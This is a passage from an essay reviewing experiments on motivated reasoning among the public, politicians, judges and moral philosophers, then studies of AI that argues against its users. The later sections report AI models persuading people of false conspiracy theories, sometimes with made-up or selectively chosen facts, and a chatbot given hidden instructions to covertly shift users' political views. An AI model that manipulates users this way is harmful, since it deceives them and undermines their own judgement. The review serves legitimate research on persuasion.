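The main analysis compared people with high and low scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers support for strict authority and traditional values. For high scorers, the concordant answer was that extremism had increased, and for low scorers, that it had fallen. The table below shows how many people read the prayer room figures correctly. The numbers for after the written explanation were calculated from the averages that Gustafsson and colleagues report.

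| Participants | Right answer | First experiment: before → after written explanation | Second experiment: before → after adding percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | Concordant | 54% → 56% | 64% → 64% |
| High scorers | Discordant | 31% → 47% | 31% → 62% |
| Low scorers | Concordant | 71% → 75% | 66% → 87% |
| Low scorers | Discordant | 52% → 61% | 47% → 74% |

In the second experiment, high scorers became twice as accurate on unwelcome figures and no more accurate on welcome ones, so their bias fell from 33 points to 2. Low scorers' bias fell from 19 points to 13. The written explanation also seemed to reduce the bias, but Gustafsson and colleagues call that change slight, and it was not statistically significant. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 40 people, so the first experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Neither experiment included people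 who saw the same table twice without help, so some of the gains may have come from a second try.

Both kinds of help included the same percentages, but people in the first experiment had to read a paragraph to find them. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many didn't read it. People could also skim an explanation from any other adviser, including an AI system, and keep their first impression.

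Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues, in which people read that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent somewhere between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher figures were more likely, while people less favourable to guns tended to think the lower ones were. This bias shrank substantially when people saw a graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely.

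These results suggest that bias shrinks when a display leaves little to interpret, which fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. Baker and colleagues found as much bias on easy tables as on hard ones, but even the easy tables required people to work out the proportions. Yu and Opfer's diagram fits the pattern less well because it showed the proportions directly. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that clear presentation may not help if people dismiss the source as unreliable.

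### Asking for research and paying for accuracy

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) also tried to make people approach a question more carefully. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, they asked 746 people, most of them British, to spend about ten minutes researching either medical treatments or immigration policy. Some searched the internet freely, while others used a website that paired articles with rebuttals. Participants then read a table about a skin cream or about whether stricter entry rules had reduced radicalization among immigrants.

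The two kinds of research led to similar accuracy. Political outlook still affected how people read the immigration table, and this bias showed no sign of varying with numeracy. Every participant did some research, so we can't tell whether research helped. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with 41% in Kahan's original experiment, which suggests that any benefit was small. Some participants also had trouble with the rebuttal website.

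Reading about both sides may have been too general to help participants with the problem that followed. Connor and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on a different kind of puzzle, in which numerate people did better when they had to give reasons for both the right and the wrong answer. Ballarini and Sloman's small study of Brown students also found a benefit from comparing competing interpretations of the same data. Making people consider a specific alternative may therefore work better than assigning general reading, but neither study is strong evidence that it reduces political bias.

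Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to be accurate without telling them how. In May 2021, Chung and colleagues gave 3,050 Americans a table showing whether Covid cases had risen or fallen in cities that required masks. They promised two-thirds of the participants a dollar for the right answer before showing the table. About 42% answered correctly whether or not they could earn the dollar. The online sample matched the American population on some characteristics but was not drawn at random.

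Payment may still have reduced the bias a little. Among more numerate people, the estimated gap between concordant and discordant tables was 15 points without payment and 9 with it. Among less numerate people, it fell from 4 points to roughly zero. But these estimates were too uncertain to show that payment helped. Chung and colleagues also found that, in the paid group, the bias was significantly larger among more numerate people than among less numerate people (P = 0.023). In the unpaid group, which was half the size, the difference was similar but not statistically significant (P = 0.073).

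That result counts against the idea that numerate people are biased only because they have no reason to be careful. However, a dollar is a small reward, and payment can't help someone who doesn't know how to compare the rows. Chung and colleagues cite other studies in which payment did reduce partisan differences, mostly when people had to recall facts or interpret written information. They also cite evidence that people who accept an unwelcome fact may then question the credibility of its source, so reading the data more fairly doesn't guarantee a fairer conclusion.

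In an unplanned analysis, payment seemed to reduce bias among conservatives by 24 to 30 points but increase it by 15 points among more numerate liberals. The increase is worrying because, if it is real, some skilled people used their extra effort to reach the answer they preferred. But the estimated changes are larger than the average bias in the study, which suggests that they are very imprecise. They deserve little weight unless another study finds the same thing.

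### When more thinking pushes people apart

*Reasoning about climate change* provides better evidence that extra thinking drives people further apart. Bago, Rand and Pennycook ran two experiments, with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans, who rated their agreement with six arguments on a scale from 0 to 100. Three arguments supported the scientific consensus on climate change, three opposed it, and none mentioned a party or a politician. As in the headline experiment, some people had to remember a pattern of dots and answer within a time limit, in this case 28 seconds. Others could take as long as they liked.

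Since most Republicans in the study believed that humans cause climate change, the researchers could separate party from belief. Thinking longer made believers agree less with arguments against human-caused climate change, by 8.1 points in the first experiment and 8.5 in the second. It made deniers agree with those arguments more, by 13.2 and 10.1 points. Republicans followed the same pattern, with believers agreeing less and deniers agreeing more.

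At first, extra thinking also seemed to strengthen the influence of party, but this effect disappeared when the analysis included people's beliefs about climate change (P = 0.77 and 0.79). Here too, party loyalty may have shaped those beliefs earlier. In the first experiment, participants stated their beliefs only after reading the arguments, so the arguments could have influenced their answers. In the second, participants stated their beliefs beforehand, and the results were similar.

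Thinking longer led climate deniers to agree more with arguments against the scientific consensus. This effect appeared in both experiments, but its size is uncertain because only about 15% of participants were deniers. Whether it counts as bias depends on how deniers used the extra time. They may have been reasoning in good faith by checking the arguments against everything they believed, which Bago and colleagues think is the simplest explanation. But they accept that their experiments can't rule out that deniers used the time to find excuses for keeping their view.

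Extra thinking made no significant difference to how believers or deniers rated arguments that supported the scientific consensus. Bago and colleagues suggest that people had heard these arguments before and already knew what they thought of them. In a separate survey of 4,733 people, they found that the supporting arguments were more familiar, and that extra thinking increased the influence of prior beliefs most for the least familiar arguments (r = −0.64). They take this as evidence against the idea that people were defending their beliefs, since people should have stronger beliefs to defend when the arguments are familiar. I think this inference is weak, because people may already have rebuttals to familiar arguments and need time to invent them only for new ones.

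The time limit may also have contributed to the result. The researchers chose 28 seconds because an earlier group had taken about that long, on average, just to read an argument, so many hurried participants may not have finished reading. People who haven't understood an unfamiliar argument can't judge whether it fits their beliefs, so part of the apparent effect of thinking may come from having time to finish reading.

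More recent evidence suggests that complicated subjects allow more bias. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment on topics such as climate change and public health. People with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their position. On some topics, though, people with higher ability showed more motivated judgement, and more complex topics produced more motivated judgement. This fits the British finding that bias shrank when the answer was easier to see.

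The climate experiments suggest that the effect of more thinking on a committed political group depends on what its members already believe. Extra time should help them reject bad arguments if most of their relevant beliefs are sound, but it may make them more receptive to bad arguments that support an important false belief. Advisers who supply many new arguments could strengthen both effects, because extra thinking mattered most for unfamiliar arguments.

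### Minutes of thought and years of reflection

Participants in these experiments didn't think for long. In the Swedish study, the typical participant spent 32 seconds on a table under time pressure and 56 seconds without it. The climate and headline experiments also compared restricted thinking with the ordinary attention people give to a survey. These experiments therefore show the effect of thinking less than usual, and thinking much more than usual could have a different effect.

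These experiments also provide little evidence about entrenchment, because they mostly measured whether people read a table correctly, believed a headline or agreed with an argument. Even the climate experiments did not measure people's beliefs both before and after they read the arguments. A denier might have liked an opposing argument more after thinking about it without becoming more certain that climate change is a hoax.

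The larger difficulty is that the questions had right answers, so extra thinking could expose a mistake about whether a table supports a conclusion or a headline is true. Reflection on values includes some questions like this, such as whether a policy makes people poorer. But if a ruling group asks how much freedom it should give up for equality, a table of data can't supply the answer. Its members would have to judge arguments largely by whether they fit what they already think, much as participants did with unfamiliar arguments about the climate.

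Over years, a small initial error could grow if people accept the arguments that fit their beliefs and then use those arguments to judge the next ones. But years of reflection also allow time for predictions to fail and for colleagues to object, whereas the participants in these experiments worked alone for a few minutes. We don't know which effect would be stronger.

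## Politicians, judges and moral philosophers

Unlike politicians, most participants in the experiments described so far had no power over policy, and unlike judges and philosophers, they had no professional training in judging evidence or arguments. If citizens misread political data because their mistakes have no consequences for them, politicians might read it more accurately, since they act on it. But politicians also tend to hold stronger views, and they have supporters to please.

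### Politicians who received more evidence

In November 2014, Danish researchers invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take part in experiments, and 954 did. Danish councils run schools, roads and care for the elderly, and regularly decide whether to hand a service to a private company. The parties have argued about this for decades, so the researchers first asked the councillors whether they preferred public or private provision.

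In two of the experiments, councillors saw how many people were satisfied or dissatisfied with two schools or two road maintenance suppliers. As in the skin cream problem, they had to compare proportions. One supplier satisfied 84% of its users and the other 75%. When the suppliers had neutral names, about three-quarters of councillors chose the right one, whatever their politics. When the names revealed which supplier was public and which was private, accuracy depended heavily on politics. The researchers estimated that 84 to 98% of the councillors most favourable to the better supplier's sector would answer correctly, but only 38 to 61% of those most opposed to it. The pattern was slightly weaker in a sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes, but the difference between them and the councillors was not statistically significant.

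The third experiment varied the amount of evidence. Councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre using figures for one, three or five types of treatment. For each councillor, the same centre did better on every treatment, with a success rate of about 83% against 75%. The researchers expected the bias to shrink as the evidence accumulated. Instead, when the private centre did better, the gap between the councillors most and least favourable to private provision grew from 28 points with one set of figures to 50 points with five. When the public centre did better, the increase was similar but not statistically significant.

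The gap grew mainly because extra evidence helped the councillors who liked what it showed. Their estimated accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, while the accuracy of those who disliked it changed little. So more evidence did not reduce councillors' reliance on their existing attitudes and may have increased it, but the experiment does not show that it hardened anyone's views. Five sets of figures also take more work to read than one. In the British experiments by Gustafsson and colleagues, bias fell sharply among some participants when the table included the percentages, so clearer evidence may help where more evidence doesn't.

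In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the Danish team, still expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually. They argue that few Danish politicians could keep denying unambiguous evidence and remain credible enough to get elected. The experiments didn't test this, and the need to stay credible would protect only against errors that voters notice and punish.

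Politicians can also accept unwelcome evidence and change what they say they value. In another experiment, left-leaning politicians generally ranked academic results below pupils' well-being, but they reversed that ranking when they saw figures in which public schools outperformed private schools academically. They had read the figures correctly, so a test of whether people can read a table would have missed the bias.

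### Politicians who had to justify their answers

A second Danish experiment tested whether having to defend an answer to an opponent makes people more careful. It gave 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public satisfaction figures for two providers of elder care. Before seeing the figures, some participants learned that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share of right answers among people whose attitudes conflicted most with the figures and those whose attitudes fitted them best.

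| Participants | Had to justify their answer | Most unwelcome figures | Most welcome figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | No | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors | Yes | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public | No | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify their answers made councillors more biased. It seemed to make the public less biased, though that change was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.09). The difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. Lack of effort doesn't explain the councillors' result, because in a separate experiment, councillors who had to justify their choice between two schools spent 21% longer looking at the information than those who didn't.

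The researchers suspected that politicians learn this reaction on the job. Having to justify their answers increased the bias among councillors who had served for at least five years, but had no effect on those elected the year before. Experienced councillors also argued differently, tending to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them and turning more often to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. Interest in politics doesn't seem to be the cause, because the most politically interested members of the public were the ones whose bias fell. But these comparisons were exploratory, and councillors who win several elections may have differed from the others from the start.

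The wording of the task may also have contributed. While choosing an answer, participants could see a question asking what they would emphasize "to persuade the other person". This invites people to argue a case, which experienced politicians have the most practice doing. They might have reacted differently if asked to explain how they had worked out the answer.

Some kinds of outside scrutiny do seem to help. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that American state legislators were less likely to get a poor rating from fact-checkers after receiving letters about the reputational and electoral risks of misstatements. The letters warned legislators that someone might check whether their claims were true, whereas the Danish councillors' task was to win an argument.

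### Judges and lawyers

Judges, unlike politicians, have a duty to set their politics aside. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether judges can do so in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. The researchers asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two invented cases, each of which depended on the meaning of an ambiguous law.

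The first law banned leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally, and half read that they were construction workers who planned to drink it while building a border fence. The defendants' identity has no bearing on whether the containers count as debris, but it affected how the public ruled. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers.

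The second case concerned a police officer who had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that a law prohibited it. The centre either gave women information about abortion or counselled them on alternatives. Participants had to decide whether the officer's ignorance of the law was a defence.

Averaged over the two cases, the public's verdicts shifted 22 percentage points (±6) in the direction that suited their outlook. The estimates were −5 points (±12) for judges and 2 points (±14) for lawyers, so neither showed any sign of bias. The estimate for law students was 12 points (±14), which is too uncertain to show whether they were unbiased or as biased as the public.

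The same judges and lawyers were divided by outlook over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, much as the public was. Their training therefore seems to have prevented such divisions only when they reasoned about law. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", an ability to recognize familiar types of case and notice the features that matter legally. On this account, judges ignore the politics of a case partly because they have learned to focus on those features.

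This is an exception to Kahan's own view that reflective people are the most prone to identity-protective cognition. In another large sample, state judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, compared with about 0.65 for the public. If greater reflection always strengthened the bias, judges should have been more biased than the public in these cases.

The experiment can't show that judges are completely unbiased. The results were 20 times more likely if judges had no bias than if they had a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times more likely than if they had a bias of 5 points. The judges were also volunteers deciding invented cases, and they knew that the study was about legal reasoning. Studies of real rulings often find that judges' politics predict their decisions. Kahan and colleagues reply that such studies cover only disputes that people chose to litigate, which are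 more likely than other disputes to divide judges. They also argue that some of the disagreement reflects moral judgements that the law requires judges to make.

In an experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, judges and law students considered studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. Politics affected the students' rulings on whether to admit the studies as evidence, but not the judges' rulings. When deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional, both groups tended to follow their politics, regardless of the evidence on deterrence.

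Kahan and colleagues don't count this as bias, because deciding whether a punishment is constitutional requires moral as well as factual judgement. If they're right, judges' training protects them when they can treat their values as irrelevant to the question, which a group asking what it should value can't do.

### Why philosophers are the closest case

Moral philosophers reflect on values for a living. They compare cases, look for principles that explain their judgements, and revise one or the other when they conflict. They are also skilled reasoners who score unusually well on the cognitive reflection test. Of the professions studied, theirs comes closest to what a ruling group would do if it reflected carefully on its values.

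Most experiments on moral philosophers use versions of the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save them is to push a man with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Many people accept the first act but not the second. One justification is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect.

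The order in which people see moral cases should not affect their judgements of them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order changed philosophers' judgements about as much as it changed other people's. It also affected which principles the philosophers later endorsed. When two pairs of cases came in an order that made the acts seem morally different, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 28% when the order made the acts seem alike. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

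In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Instead of the pushing case, some participants saw a third case, in which pulling a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated their two cases as morally equivalent when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. The shift among other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

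Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. It can choose a programme that will certainly save 200 of them, or one with a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same options were worded in terms of how many would die.

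Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had stable opinions about them were also no less affected.

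The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is weaker. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the switch came first and 62% when it came second, not a detectable difference. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the original, too few for a proper comparison. The choice of cases did affect answers about another principle. After reading the trapdoor case, 32% of philosophers said harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read the pushing case (P = 0.02).

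The order effects on judgements are better supported. Later studies have confirmed them, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), on the philosophy site Daily Nous. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* that personality was linked to judgements about free will even among philosophers who were experts on the subject.

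An order effect on the rating of a single case could be reasonable. Someone who has just judged it wrong to push the man may notice a similarity and reconsider whether to flip the switch. But participants in the first study had all seen the same cases by the time they endorsed a principle, so if they had been learning from comparisons, the order should no longer have mattered. Most philosophers in the second study also knew the trolley problem already, so they had little new to learn from it.

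In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the use of thought experiments in ethics and argues that expertise with them depends on how philosophers consider the scenarios. This is a reasonable objection to treating a survey as a test of philosophical work. Philosophers normally develop a view over years, publish it and answer critics, which might remove errors in their first responses. But no experiment described here tested whether it does. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that some philosophers are expert enough to resist these effects, though they haven't found evidence of such a group.

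These order effects suggest how reflection could entrench a mistake. A person makes a judgement for an irrelevant reason, adopts a principle that fits it, and then uses the principle to decide later cases. Skill in finding principles could make this more likely. In the first study, philosophers shifted their view of the doctrine of double effect to match their judgements of the cases, and non-philosophers did not. But on a different principle only the non-philosophers shifted, so it isn't clear that training makes the problem worse. The order effects themselves aren't motivated reasoning, because people have no wish or group loyalty that depends on the order of trolley problems. They aren't entrenchment either, because the philosophers' views moved too easily.

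### What each profession rewards and how it learns of its errors

Political forecasts, unlike moral philosophy, can eventually be checked against events. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed tens of thousands of predictions that 284 political and economic experts made over roughly two decades. He called experts who explained events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs were less accurate and more overconfident, whether they were on the left or the right. They did especially badly on long-range predictions in their own field, where they knew the most. When their predictions failed, they were quicker to say that they had almost been right or had only misjudged the timing. This is probably the best evidence from outside experiments that knowledge can strengthen a committed person's errors. However, the experts chose their own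 style of thinking, so we can't be sure that commitment to one idea caused the errors.

The contrast between hedgehogs and foxes also suggests that feedback isn't enough if people can explain it away, which is harder to do when someone records exact predictions and scores them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude from their results that feedback-based training and social support may reduce bias more effectively than further reflection, and they cite research on forecasting teams. They also describe a study in which the wording of the disease problem affected intelligence analysts more than college students. Analysts handle uncertain information every day, so practice alone doesn't seem to remove this bias.

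The table below compares the professions by what their members gain from being accurate and how soon they find out when they are wrong. The second and third columns describe ordinary working conditions, which the experiments did not measure.

| Profession | What usually earns rewards | How members learn of errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Defending a consistent position | Slowly, and opponents and supporters disagree about what went wrong | Biased in their own field, and more so when they had to justify themselves |
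| Judges | Applying the law in a way other lawyers accept | Through appeals and criticism, often after months or years | No detectable bias on legal problems, but divided on other issues |
| Moral philosophers | Original and well-defended arguments | Through critics, but no event shows that a moral view is false | As affected by order and wording as other people |
| Political forecasters | Often a confident and interesting story | When events occur, if someone has recorded the prediction | Less accurate when attached to one big idea |

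Shared professional standards probably protected the judges. Judges on both sides learn the same standards during their training, and they have to give reasons that colleagues with different politics will recognize as law. Quick feedback can't be the explanation, because an appeal is slow and reveals only what other judges think. Familiarity with the subject isn't enough either, since the Danish councillors were biased even when reading about services they were responsible for.

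Lawyers, like politicians, earn a living by arguing for one side, yet they showed no detectable bias when Kahan and colleagues asked them to decide as a judge would. This complicates any explanation based only on rewards. Perhaps people who have learned a role that requires them to set their politics aside can do so when asked to take on that role. But no study gave politicians, lawyers and philosophers the same task, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the contrast.

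If these explanations are right, a committed ruling group would have little of the judges' protection. Its members would be more like the experienced councillors, because they would gain standing by defending the group's position, and nobody with different politics would be there to reject weak justifications. The group could still create a similar check on factual questions by recording its predictions and letting outsiders score them. On questions of value, it would be like the philosophers, even with AI advisers, because no outcome would show that it had adopted the wrong principle.

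## Experiments with AI that argues against its user

A ruling group with no opponents left could ask an AI system to challenge it. For this to help, people with firm convictions would first have to change their minds when an AI gives them evidence against their views. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether this happens in experiments with thousands of people. In most of the experiments, people shifted their views, though usually only part of the way. The experiments also show that AI can move people towards false beliefs.

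### Tailored evidence for conspiracy believers

Psychologists often treat conspiracy theories as the standard example of beliefs that resist evidence, and usually explain that people hold them because they need to feel certain or in control, or because their group holds them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had used rebuttals that were too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and committed believers often know more about it than the people arguing with them.

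Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed each response into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some participants, chosen at random, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was given their evidence and instructed to change their minds. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

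In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the others, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that their belief had recovered.

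These figures come from the original article, which contained errors. According to Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 people, in which belief still fell by about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, who ran the fact-checking study of state legislators, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The main finding therefore looks secure, even if some figures change.

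### Whether the facts did the work

Participants might have changed their minds because they trusted a machine to be neutral, because it was polite, or because its long replies wore them down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The table gives some results from its first experiment, with 1,290 Americans.

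| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI used no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing evidence, clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. Because this change removed specific facts, sources and logical argument together, we can't tell which of these mattered most. The other features may also matter a little, since each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

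In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else. The messenger doesn't seem to matter much either. In an experiment with 955 people, described in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, according to Costello and colleagues.

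Costello and colleagues conclude that conspiracy believers respond to evidence far more than a strong theory of motivated reasoning allows. The results fit Kunda's weaker version better, since an AI that answers each reason people give leaves them with less justification for believing what they want. But the results would fit equally well if believers had no special motive and had just never heard a good reply.

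### Persuading people of something false

In the experiments above, researchers told the AI to argue against theories that were mostly false, so persuading people usually also moved them closer to the truth. To test persuasion separately from correction, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue either for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories in their first three experiments as false.

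GPT-4o, in its public version with normal safeguards, was allowed to make things up. It raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. An earlier experiment without those safeguards had similar results, and its participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when they supported the theory.

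When told to use only accurate claims, the model still lowered belief in the theory by 11.0 points when it argued against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for anyone who relies on an AI adviser. Suppose that the theories are false and that the adviser argues for the true side with probability p. Using the figures for GPT-4o, the average movement towards the truth is:

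without the instruction: 12.9p − 11.9(1 − p)

with the instruction: 11.0p − 4.6(1 − p)

Without the instruction, people end up better informed on average only if the adviser is on the right side more than 48% of the time. The instruction lowers that threshold to 29%. If the adviser picked its side at random, with even odds, people would move towards the truth by half a point without the instruction and by about three points with it.

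However, the AI could mislead people with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory raised belief by 11 or 12 points in the two experiments without the instruction, and by 5 points in the experiment with it. A group that checked every statement its adviser made could therefore still reach a false conclusion.

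Some results also suggested that truth has an advantage. Changes in belief of 40 points or more were about twice as common when the AI without safeguards argued against a theory as when it argued for one. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. The effect also depended on the model. In a later experiment, four of the most advanced models of the time were told to support a theory. Three raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

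AI's persuasive power seems to come largely from how much information it can supply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. Relative to a neutral chat, AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points out of 100. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

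The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to notice the inaccuracies, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

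Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The change in conspiracy beliefs had lasted for at least two months, but we can't tell whether the results differ because of the subject or because those researchers checked sooner.

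### Covert arguments and suspected bias

Because people rarely argue with an AI outside an experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some participants' chatbots hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

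Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mentioned, but this explains only part of the difference between the covert chatbot's effect and the open conversation's. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.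 In addition, the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, when they were fresher.

A ruling group that asked an AI about its own values would raise the subject itself, so the open conversation is the better comparison. In that conversation, supporters of a basic income moved by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, in opposite directions. The AI argued against whatever each person already thought, so the case they heard depended on their starting view and not on the merits of the policy. Both sides could have come closer to the right view only if it lay between them. When someone believes a false conspiracy theory, a fact-checker can tell whether they have moved closer to the truth, but on questions of value it would be much harder to tell whether a person had been corrected or only persuaded.

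The AI's effect also depends on which political party people think it favours. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, along with facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive.

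Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, but by only 0.86 points (28% less) among those who saw the strongest warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison think fits motivated reasoning better than loss of interest. But a reader who only wants to be accurate would also scrutinize a slanted source. Under either explanation, a group that regards an AI as the product of its enemies will probably learn less from it, even when its arguments are sound.

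### Whether committed and knowledgeable people moved less

If people use their knowledge to defend beliefs that matter to them, committed and knowledgeable people should be the hardest to persuade. The table shows the results of each set of experiments.

| Experiments | More committed people | More knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Moved less when the theory mattered more to them | No consistent difference by education |
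| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* | Possibly moved less (9.8 points against 14.7, P = 0.112) | Better-educated people possibly moved less (P = 0.056) |
| Costello and colleagues, arguing for and against | No test, because everyone began unsure | Better-educated people moved slightly less |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI's lead over humans was larger among people who disagreed at first | AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue |
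| Velez and colleagues | No difference for covert argument; possibly moved less in the open conversation | No result reported |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The warning worked about equally on strong and weak partisans | The warning worked about equally whatever people said they knew |

The result for Hackenburg and colleagues is AI's advantage over people, and the result for DiGiuseppe and Robison is the effect of the warning. Neither measures how far participants moved in total.

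Commitment seems to reduce the effect without removing it. In the 2024 experiments, people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by 5.8 points, less than half the average, though the true figure could be anywhere from just above 0 to 11. Costello and colleagues looked for types of people for whom the conversation had no effect or strengthened their belief, and found none, so the experiments give no sign that arguing with committed believers entrenches them.

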